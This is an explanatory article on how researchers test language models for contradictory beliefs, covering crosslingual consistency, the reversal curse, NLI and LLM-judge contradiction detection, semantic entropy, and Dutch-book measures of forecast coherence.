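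The gap was widest for the smallest models. Given one true and one false claim in English, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters would rate the true one higher about 86% of the time. In Arabic, the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing.

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and concluded that models are improving. They estimated how much of a model's success in one language carries over to others. A score of 0.8 means that a model that always answers a question correctly in the original language would answer it correctly in another about 80% of the time. They consider the problem nearly solved on two of their three sets of questions, including one on mathematics.

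The questions in the other set are about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS 120B, answered these correctly in other languages 25.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the 20B version. Both had a carry-over score of about 0.82, so the larger model recalled more facts but was no better at using them in another language.

A model might fail in a second language because it doesn't connect the names in that language with those in the first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, using 12 open models and 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each fact and pair of languages, they asked the model the question in both languages and had it translate the names of the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris, in both directions. They counted the fact as "aligned" if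 at least one of the four translations was right.

Gemma 3 12B passed the translation test in over 99% of cases but answered the question correctly in both languages in only 64%. Only some of the other 36% were conflicts, because the model's average accuracy of 73% implies that it was right in just one language in about half of them and wrong in both in the rest.

Being able to translate the names therefore isn't enough for consistent answers, but it seems to be necessary. When all four translations failed, models answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

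Putting the English name in brackets after the original one also helped. Liu and colleagues took the facts that a model knew in at least one of two languages and measured the share it knew in both. Adding the English name raised this share from 78% to 83% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 39% to 55% for OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mainly on English text. The bracketed name supplies the link between the two names, much as a tester might add "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" to the store.

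### Learning one thing twice

When a model can translate a name but fails to use what it knows under the other version, it may have learned the same thing twice, in two separate places. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, show that this can happen in small models. They gave each model up to eight copies of its vocabulary, as if English existed in eight codes with no symbols in common, and wrote each training text in one of the codes.

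The models learned more slowly as the number of codes grew, whereas an ideal learner would notice that all the codes follow the same patterns and learn English once. In one comparison, a model with eight codes took five times as many training steps as a model with one to reach the same level. But models could share what they learned across codes: those that started with identical internal numbers for matching symbols learned about as fast with several codes as with one.

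Howe and Wingate then added training texts that gave the same passage in two codes. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but with only two codes they still learned each code largely separately. With eight codes, translation data helped if there was enough of it. For a model with about a billion parameters, half of all the training data had to be translations.

So a model can learn how two vocabularies match without combining what it has learned in each. If this also happens with names, a model could learn that Twain was Clemens and still store separate facts under each name. The experiment is deliberately extreme, though, because real languages share many words and names. Howe and Wingate say the effect may disappear in larger models.

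### Identities that work in only one direction

Language models that learn a fact in one direction, such as "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", don't always learn the reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training facts put the name first, the model had the same trouble supplying names from descriptions.

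Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But when Berglund and colleagues asked it to name the children of the parents it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time. GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so the problem was not a failure to understand that identity works both ways.

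The reversal curse is a gap in what a model can recall, not a contradiction, because a model that can't name Pfeiffer's son hasn't denied that he is Tom Cruise. Tests for it need care. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two terms doesn't always give a valid conclusion. For example, "Rex is a dog" doesn't imply "a dog is Rex".

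The gap is much smaller in newer models. Calderon and colleagues first identified facts that a model could supply when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to them. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of these facts when the question followed the order in Wikipedia and 74% when it reversed the order. Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse in the reverse direction, so they could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce.

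Training can also reduce the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the training data of a one-billion-parameter model raised its success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied two methods that train small models to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. Both methods helped the models answer reversed questions, but only if the training sometimes hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were still far apart, with no sign of a shared representation. If the two directions are separate, later training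 could correct one and leave the other unchanged.

### Asking whether the names match

Three questions are enough to tell apart the different kinds of failure:

1. Did Mark Twain write *Huckleberry Finn*?
2. Did Samuel Clemens write *Huckleberry Finn*?
3. Are Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens the same person?

Suppose the model answers yes to the first question. The result then depends on the other two:

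| Did Clemens write it? | Are they the same person? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Contradictory under both the syntactic and the referential criterion |
| No | No, or doesn't know | Contradictory under the referential criterion only |
| Doesn't know | Yes | Not contradictory, but the model has missed a consequence of its beliefs |
| Doesn't know | No, or doesn't know | Not contradictory, but the model lacks the information that links the two sentences |

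The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation, because mentioning the link between two names can change the answers, as Liu and colleagues' bracketed names did. The test also needs pairs of names that belong to different people, or a model that always answered "the same" would pass. The third question includes both names, so the model only has to recognize the link, and the reversal curse seems to affect recognition less than recall.

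Nishida and colleagues did ask about identity, but they tested only Pythia-12B. A typical question was whether "NYT" is an initialism for *The New York Times*, and others used misspelled names or the names of similar things. The model accepted 33.4% of the true matches and rejected 71.1% of the false ones. These average about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may simply have been bad at this kind of question.

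They also compared the results only by type of name, not for each fact. Pythia-12B accepted just under half of the true matches for both initialisms and long names, although initialisms disrupted its answers more. The results therefore don't show how many answers changed even though the model knew the names matched.

Liu and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact, but they had the model translate the names instead of asking it whether two names refer to the same thing. Their results come closest to showing that models can know two names match and still answer differently. But a model passed if it got just one of four translations right, so in some of these cases it may have linked the two names for Paris but not the two names for France. Ohmer and colleagues had the model itself produce the equivalent question, which builds the control into their method.

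The other studies don't include this control. When a model in Ahmad and colleagues' study affirms a claim in English and denies it in Polish, the two answers can't both be true. But the model, like Pierre, may be unable to discover the conflict by reasoning. To rule that out, a tester would have to ask the model whether the Polish sentence is a translation of the English one.

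## Can a program tell when two answers conflict in meaning?

One-word answers are easy to compare, even across languages. Most chatbot answers are longer, and the tester usually has no list of constraints to check them against. Suppose a model writes in one place that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, and in another that he was born in 1960. A person spots the conflict at once because everyone has only one birth date. A program has to either learn to detect it from sentence pairs that people have labelled or ask a language model.

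### Learning from labelled pairs

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier, like the one that supplied ConCoRD's constraints, takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is, "contradiction" means that the hypothesis is false if the premise is true, and "neutral" covers everything else. Training adjusts the classifier so that its labels match the ones people gave.

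Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) created the best-known training set, SNLI, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed online workers photo captions without the photos and asked for three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were, in that order, "there are animals outdoors", "some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "the pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers produced most of the 570,152 caption pairs.

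Four more workers then labelled 56,951 of these pairs. All five labels matched for 58% of them, and at least three matched for 98%. The workers agreed most on contradictions and least on neutral pairs.

### One boat or two?

The labels also depend on whether the two sentences are taken to refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" conflicts with "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat.

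Bowman and colleagues saw problems with both policies. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, only sweeping general claims can contradict each other. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both an appointment and a lunch. Bowman and colleagues used photographs to make the assumption of a shared event natural. Two captions of one photo describe the same scene, so an annotator could take "a dog" in both to be the same dog. On this assumption, the boat sentences contradict each other.

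A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat two sentences as describing the same scene even when they don't. All five SNLI annotators said that "a man is driving down a lonely road" contradicts "a black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people". In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out that the right label is probably "neutral" if the sentences aren't assumed to describe the same scene.

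In one study, researchers paired factual claims with Wikipedia sentences from articles other than the one that settles the claim, and labelled 1,143 pairs by hand. Only 66 were contradictions. A classifier trained on five datasets found 92% of these, but only 16% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions really were. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, given eight examples, found only 59% of the contradictions, but 37% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were real ones. An NLI model labelled a claim about coal in Wales as contradicting a sentence about prospecting for rare-earth elements.

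The error rate in ordinary use is lower than these figures, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs that another NLI classifier had labelled as entailments or contradictions. But a tester who compares answers about many subjects will still produce plenty of unrelated pairs.

Reference may also explain why the order of the sentences matters to a classifier. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so swapping them should not change the label. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) swapped the sentences in 3,023 pairs that a classifier had correctly labelled as contradictions. The classifier kept the label for 79.5% of the pairs and labelled nearly all the others neutral.

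Blanck and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a notion of contradiction that requires the premise to be possible, as the caption of a real photo always is. Under this notion, swapping the two sentences changes the label only if the new premise is impossible, and few captions describe impossible scenes. In half of the 50 pairs they examined whose label changed, the swap put "the man" before "a man", which can sound as if a second man has appeared. Only 8 of 50 pairs that kept their label had this pattern.

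Language models have a similar fault. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about one contradiction in ten between mathematical sentences depended on their order.

### How strict should the definition be?

Even when two sentences are clearly about the same thing, researchers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Under the strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true in any possible world. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, thought this too narrow to be useful, so they also count sentences that are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". For example, they say that a sentence in which Sally sells John a boat contradicts one in which John sells Sally a boat, although both sales could have happened.

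They also count conflicting reports as contradictions. After police shot Jean Charles de Menezes at a London Underground station in 2005, eyewitnesses said he had jumped over the turnstile, while leaked documents suggested he had walked in casually. Both sentences can be accurate about what the eyewitnesses said and the documents suggested, but the events they describe conflict.

Some newer work defines contradiction strictly. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) instructs a model to use the label "contradiction" only when the hypothesis is "logically false" given the premise.

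*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed rubric for judging whether a chatbot's reply contradicts itself. The judge must point to two passages that cannot both be true and that concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions and at the same time. The reply must also present both as valid, without withdrawing either or offering it as only a possibility. For example, a reply contradicts itself if it lists the person the user asked about as fourth in the row and then concludes "therefore, the fifth".

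The three definitions give different verdicts on simple cases:

| Case | Strict definition | "Extremely unlikely" | 2026 rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally sold John a boat; John sold Sally a boat | No | Yes | No |
| Witnesses said he jumped; documents suggest he walked | No | Yes | No |
| "x is 3. No, that was wrong, x is 5." | Yes, if the judge compares "x is 3" with "x is 5" | Yes, on the same comparison | No |

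The rubric is the best of the three for testing what a model believes. A model that relays two conflicting reports may believe neither, and one that corrects itself has withdrawn its first claim.

Feinmann (2023), in *Contradictoriness*, argues that the standard logical definitions don't capture which sentences people hear as contradictory. "John was killed, and he didn't die" sounds contradictory, but not because of its form. "Bachelors have wives" cannot be true, yet it sounds merely false, whereas "bachelors have wives and aren't married" sounds contradictory. In another example, everyone in the conversation takes it for granted that a city called Tajiff is in Cuba:

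- Benjamin is in Tajiff, and he isn't in Cuba.
- Benjamin is in Tajiff, and Tajiff isn't in Cuba.

The two sentences are true in the same circumstances, but Feinmann hears a contradiction only in the first. Feinmann attributes the difference to "predicate connection". The first sentence says two incompatible things about Benjamin, while the second says one thing about Benjamin and another about Tajiff, so it sounds like a mistake about geography.

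These are Feinmann's own judgements, not survey results. If most people share them, the human labels in NLI datasets probably reflect them, and a classifier could treat two pairs of sentences differently even though the pairs are true in the same circumstances.

### Grouping answers by meaning

One common method uses NLI to measure how much a model's answers to a single question vary. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced this measure, called semantic entropy. It takes three steps:

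1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. If each of the two entails the other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are across the groups.

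In the simple version in *HalluScan* (2026), p is the share of answers in each group, and with M groups the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + ... + p_M log p_M)

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a model names the capital of Canada four times: "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The two Toronto answers form one group, with a share of 0.5, and the others form groups of 0.25 each. With logarithms to base 2:

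H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5

Four answers that all differ in meaning get the highest possible score, 2. If the model had said "Toronto" four times, the score would be 0, even though Canada's capital is Ottawa.

Semantic entropy measures differences in meaning, which aren't always conflicts. "He was born in August 1955" entails "he was born in 1955", but the second doesn't entail the first. The program therefore puts them in separate groups, although both can be true. Like majority voting, the method compares answers to only one question at a time.

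The grouping itself is fairly reliable. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), programs that used two-way entailment agreed with people on 80 to 89% of pairs about whether two texts belonged in the same group. Semantic entropy was much less useful for finding false answers in *BEACON* (2026). Given one false answer and one true one, it would pick out the false one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It cannot detect a mistake that a model repeats every time.

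### Asking a second model

A language model can also look for contradictions directly. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, used this method on encyclopedia-style descriptions that chatbots had written. For the description of Freeman, it worked as follows:

1. A small program takes a sentence from the description, such as the one giving his date of birth as 15 August 1955, and breaks it into a subject, a relation and an object ("he", "was born", and the date).
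2. The program removes the object and asks the chatbot for a new sentence that fills the gap, given the text up to that point. The chatbot writes "He was born in 1960."
3. A second model, the judge, receives the start of the description and both sentences. It explains whether they are contradictory, then answers yes or no.
4. If it answers yes, the judge rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting detail, leaving only that Freeman was born in the United States.

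The chatbot and the judge can be the same model. Including the start of the description shows that both sentences are about Freeman, which deals with the boat problem.

The method found that ChatGPT contradicted 17.7% of its sentences when asked to write them again, and GPT-4 contradicted 15.7%. These percentages don't measure how often two sentences in the same description conflicted. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, as with the two about Freeman, who was born in 1957.

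Mündler and colleagues also compared four judges on the same ChatGPT text, using labels from human annotators. Precision is the share of a judge's reported contradictions that are real, and recall is the share of real contradictions that it reports:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Contradictions reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% | 90 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% | 99 |
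| Llama 2 70B | 95.3% | 45.8% | 48 |
| Vicuna 13B | 90.0% | 25.1% | 28 |

The last column is recall divided by precision. ChatGPT flagged almost exactly the right number of contradictions, but only because its false alarms nearly offset the real ones it missed. With Vicuna as the judge, the same text would seem to contain less than a third as many contradictions.

These models are long out of date, but newer judges also make many mistakes on difficult material. Wang and colleagues tested five judges on 2,500 replies that people had labelled. One of them, Hy3, found 69.8% of the contradictions, but only 48.8% of the contradictions it reported were real. For Seed-2.0-Pro, the judge they chose for their main study, about 54% were real. Hy3 was much better at spotting needless repetition, where 84.2% of its reports were correct, probably because repetition is visible in the wording. The test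 was deliberately hard, since three judges had disagreed on about 30% of the replies.

### Missed conflicts and false alarms

Detecting some conflicts requires background knowledge. In an example from de Marneffe and colleagues, one text says police defused rockets at a plant where about 100 people were working, and another says 100 people were injured. The texts conflict because defused rockets don't explode. Of the 131 contradictions the team collected from news reports, Wikipedia and other sources, 13% depended on knowledge of the world, compared with 27.5% of those in a standard NLI dataset.

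The verdict can therefore depend on what information the judge has. A judge that lacks the fact that Twain was Clemens can't find the conflict in the short Twain list, while one that has it may report a contradiction even if the tested model lacked it. A tester has to give the judge a list of the identities the tested model accepts, so that the judge doesn't accidentally apply the referential criterion.

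A program can mistake differences in time or scope for contradictions. De Marneffe and colleagues label two reports of an air strike as contradictory because one says that it killed more than 50 civilians and the other says that an investigation had found 28 confirmed dead "thus far". Both reports could be true if the count was unfinished. A program can also find a false conflict between sentences about different things. If it compares the diameters of Pluto's moon and Titan, it will find a conflict unless it recognises that they are different moons.

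Whether two reports conflict also depends on how often that kind of event happens. Two reports of attacks on Iraqi convoys in different places are probably about two attacks, but reports that place President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and in Washington must conflict, because it happened only once.

One possible check is to ask a model for circumstances in which both sentences would be true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) makes this a task for models. Used as a filter, the check could easily discard real contradictions, because an inventive model can find ways to reconcile a great many conflicting sentences. A tester would still have to decide whether the explanation was likely, or whether the model under test had meant it.

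Errors add up in long texts. A text of 20 sentences has 190 pairs of sentences, so a detector that raises false alarms on 4% of consistent pairs will report about eight contradictions in a consistent text. In *CLASH* (2026), As Sami, Tang and colleagues looked for conflicting rules in organisations' policy documents, where 1,700 clauses make about 1.4 million pairs. Their system picks out pairs that seem likely to conflict, then has a language model check each pair in the context of its source documents. It scored between 0.84 and 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. NLI classifiers and language models prompted with the whole document scored no more than 0.34.

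Scores like these can be too high if researchers planted the contradictions themselves. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research papers with contradictions inserted by a language model, and every reviewer did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones.

An NLI classifier that compares sentences in pairs also misses contradictions that only appear when three or more claims are combined, like the earlier example of the rain and the cancelled match. A language model can read the whole set at once, but many models fail to detect the contradiction. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which placed contradictions in long chains of claims, five open models without special training in reasoning scored zero, apparently because they carried on with the chain. Reasoning models did better, though none reached 95%, and they also did better on the contradictory map descriptions.

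### Working back to the true rate

A detector's errors can badly distort a reported contradiction rate, especially when contradictions are rare. *ConflictScore* (2026) provides realistic error rates, though its task is to find conflicts in evidence from different sources, not in a model's own answers. GPT-5.4-mini missed 9.9% of the conflicts and raised false alarms in 3.75% of the cases without one. Rounded to 10% and 4%, these rates would have the following effect on 1,000 pairs of answers:

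| Real contradictions | Found | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 40 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 45 | 38 | 8.3% |
| 500 | 450 | 20 | 47.0% |

A model that never contradicts itself still gets a reported contradiction rate of 4%. If the true rate is 5%, nearly half of the reported contradictions are false alarms. False alarms also make the differences between models look smaller. A model with 50 real contradictions has five times as many as one with 10, but its reported rate is less than twice as high.

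If the tester knows both error rates, the distortion is easy to correct. Let t be the true rate, r the reported rate, m the share of contradictions the detector misses, and f the share of consistent pairs on which it raises a false alarm. Then:

r = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

t = (r − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

With a reported rate of 8.3%, this gives (0.083 − 0.04) ÷ (1 − 0.1 − 0.04) = 0.05, the true 5%.

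The correction works only if the error rates were measured on text similar to the text being tested. Across the five datasets in *ConflictScore*, GPT-5.4-mini's false-alarm rate ranged from 0.3% to 14%. If the tester used 14% in the formula, a reported rate of 8.3% would give a negative number of contradictions.

A very low reported rate limits how common false alarms can be. When GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering, Wang and colleagues' judge reported contradictions in only 0.14% of its replies, or about 3 out of 2,415. Even if all of these were false alarms, the false-alarm rate on GPT-5.5's replies would be no higher than that. The judge reported contradictions in 34.5% of the replies from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, in the same mode. False alarms at GPT-5.5's rate would explain almost none of these, though a judge may well make more mistakes on muddled text.

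The safest way to measure a detector's error rates is to have people check a sample of its verdicts. When Mündler and colleagues tested ChatGPT on factual questions with relevant text from the web, the judge reported contradictions in 12.7% of the answers. The researchers read all the reported pairs and found that 83.8% were real, which lowers the rate to 10.6%. They call this a minimum because they hadn't looked for contradictions that the judge missed. Finding missed contradictions takes much more reading than checking reported ones. In the example with 50 real contradictions, the detector passes 917 pairs as consistent, including 5 that are real contradictions, so a person would have to read an average of about 180 of these pairs to find one.

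## When do degrees of belief contradict one another?

Most of the tests so far turn each answer into a yes or a no before looking for conflicts. This discards the model's degree of confidence, which can determine whether anything is wrong with its beliefs.

In the paradox of the preface, an author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. If the book makes 500 independent claims and the author gives each one a credence of 0.99, the chance that all 500 are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The author should then give "at least one claim is false" a credence of about 0.993. The author should therefore be very confident of each of the 501 sentences, although they cannot all be true.

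A tester who counted every credence above 0.95 as a belief would report a contradiction. To remove it, the author would have to give up a sentence that is at least 99% likely to be true. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a longer book. If the author's credence in each claim is 0.999, about 7,000 claims are enough to produce it.

Short lists can have the same problem. "It rained", "if it rained, the match was cancelled" and "the match was not cancelled" cannot all be true, but any two of them can be true while the third is false. Someone who thinks these three cases are equally likely, and rules out any other, gives each sentence a credence of 2/3, and so is right to lean towards all three.

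Credences are coherent if a total probability of 1 can be divided among the possible situations so that every sentence gets its stated credence. The author's credences pass this test. A credence of only 0.01 in "at least one claim is false" would also pass if the claims all came from one source that was either entirely right or entirely wrong. A credence below 0.01 would be incoherent, because one false claim is enough to make that sentence true.

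### Bets that guarantee a loss

Another way to test credences is to treat them as prices. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which exactly one of two events, A and B, will happen, and a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. The forecaster should then accept 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens, and 0.50 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if B happens. But anyone who buys both tickets pays 1.10 and gets back exactly 1, losing 0.10 whichever event happens.

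A set of bets like this, each fair by the believer's own credences but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that credences in a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against them.

If the credences come from a single probability distribution, every bet priced at those credences has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. No combination can therefore lose money in every outcome, which proves half of the theorem. The other half can be proved by treating each set of credences as a point. The coherent sets form a solid shape with flat sides, and a flat surface can always separate this shape from a point outside it. The slope of that surface gives the stakes for a Dutch book against the credences at that point.

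Betting may seem a strange way to judge language models, since they have no money to lose. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) instead relies on an argument about accuracy that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The argument can use the Brier score, which squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adds up the squares, so lower scores are better. The forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.41 if A happens and 0.61 if B happens. Changing the credences to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers these scores to 0.405 and 0.605. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

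This argument applies only to a believer that aims at the truth. Hofweber and colleagues think a model trained only to predict text doesn't have that aim. Its training text contradicts itself, so a good predictor of the text might well give both a sentence and its negation more than 0.5. They argue that coherence becomes a reasonable standard once developers also train the model to be truthful.

### How much could a bettor win?

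Real forecasts are rarely perfectly coherent, so a tester needs to know how far off they are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure this by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is:

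largest, over all stakes with |b₁| + ... + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of the smallest, over all outcomes j, of b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + ... + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ)

The bettor chooses the stakes with the best worst-case result. Linear programming, a standard method, finds them exactly.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model forecast how much a share's price would change the next day. The unit is the standard deviation of the share's daily returns, a measure of how much they usually vary:

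- Between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- Between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- Between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can exploit this as follows:

1. Buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges, for 0.7833 ÷ 3 = 0.2611.
2. Sell a third of a ticket on the wide range, for 0.8167 ÷ 3 = 0.2722.
3. Wait for the result. If the return is between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays a third, which covers the third that the bettor owes on the sold one. Otherwise, none of the tickets pays anything.

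The bettor makes about 0.0111 whatever happens. This is a third of the gap between 0.8167 and 0.7833, because the bettor has to spread the stake over three bets.

This number is also the distance from the forecast to the nearest coherent one, measured by the largest change to any single probability. The smallest change that works here raises the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowers the third by the same amount, giving 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. On this scale, a model certain of both a sentence and its negation would score 0.5.

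### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to 100 cases, two shares on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. The models received the share's returns for the previous 60 trading days but not its name. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session.

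All fifteen models were incoherent, but the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. To make a typical Mistral forecast coherent, at least one of its probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points.

Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data included text written after the test dates, which may have affected their accuracy scores.

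Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Randomness doesn't explain much either, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time.

The method doesn't require knowing the outcome, so Andrews and Sarkar could also ask GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times the average for the next day.

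Forecasts became less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. When the testers asked about two shares and added questions about both at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, the bettor's average profit rose by 0.0024. Some increase was likely, because adding events gives the bettor more options and can never lower this measure.

A second experiment therefore kept the number of events the same. Some sets of questions included all four parts of one event. For example, if share A falls sharply, share B's return must be in one of four ranges, so the four joint probabilities must add up to the probability that A falls sharply. Other sets had as many joint events, but their probabilities didn't have to add up to the probability of another event in the set. The connected sets had higher profits, by 0.0010 for two shares and 0.0021 for two days. This doesn't show that the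 model reasoned worse about them, because they also contain one more equation that a model can break.

**Irrelevant context.** The testers also added a short note from the person asking for the forecast. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The largest effects, roughly tenfold, came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a remark that the writer knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. One likely reason is that such a note pulls every answer in the same direction. If mentioning 70% raises both the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't, the two will add up to more than 1.

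A news headline about the company, though useful information, also made the forecasts much less coherent, and so did an instruction to start by counting how many past returns fell in each range. When the testers did the counting themselves and put the results in the question, coherence improved. All these experiments on wording used one model and one kind of forecast, so other models may respond differently.

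### Testing some relations or all of them

Earlier work tested selected relations between forecasts, instead of everything that a set of events implies. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such checks on questions about future events. The table gives five of them, with the failure rates of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites:

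| Check | Requirement | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | A and a rewording of A have the same probability | 56% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% |
| And | "A and B" is no more likely than either part, and its probability is at least the sum of theirs minus 1 | 24% |
| Conditional | The probability of A, times that of B given A, equals that of "A and B" | 41% |

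A forecast failed if it was at least as incoherent as giving 0.5 to a sentence and 0.6 to its negation. Paleka and colleagues also measured incoherence by guaranteed profit, but they imagined a market in which errors near 0 and 1 cost more. Probabilities of 0.89 for a sentence and 0.01 for its negation miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.5 and 0.6. Both pairs score 0.05 on Andrews and Sarkar's measure, but on Paleka and colleagues' measure the first scores about 0.057 and the second about 0.010. Their measure is therefore better suited to questions about rare events, where a forecast of 1% is very different from one of 11%.

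A forecaster can pass some checks without being coherent. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the conditional check because its probabilities for A and for B given A multiply to 0.25, but it gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one kind of consistency check, but results on the other checks didn't reliably improve. The adjusted forecasts could fail even the check they were adjusted for. If a model gives 0.5 to a sentence, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, averaging each forecast with the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65 for the first two, which still disagree.

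A model can pass one coherence check and still be incoherent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability instead of text, on 160 cases in which exactly one of three labels was right. Its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, and their sum was off by only 0.064 on average. But its probabilities for the three labels, which should also total 1, added up to 1.14. A model that gave each label 0.38 and each negation 0.62 would pass every negation check, yet its probabilities for the three labels would still total 1.14.

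A complete check covers only the events that the tester chose, and the computation it requires grows quickly. If each of four daily returns can fall into one of four ranges, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible outcomes, and checking coherence in general is NP-complete, like propositional satisfiability. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes limiting the number of statements that the bettor can combine. A model that is coherent against bets on pairs of statements might still lose to bets that combine three. Dragonevskiy calls these levels of coherence degrees of "understanding", though a model could pass them all and still be wrong about the world.

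Credences can also be incoherent over time. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 now, but expects to give it 0.5 on average after seeing some evidence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that a bettor can exploit this mismatch with a series of contracts, each of which the model considers fair when offered. If D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, the largest sure loss is D ÷ (1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. In the example, D is 0.1, so the model could lose about 9%.

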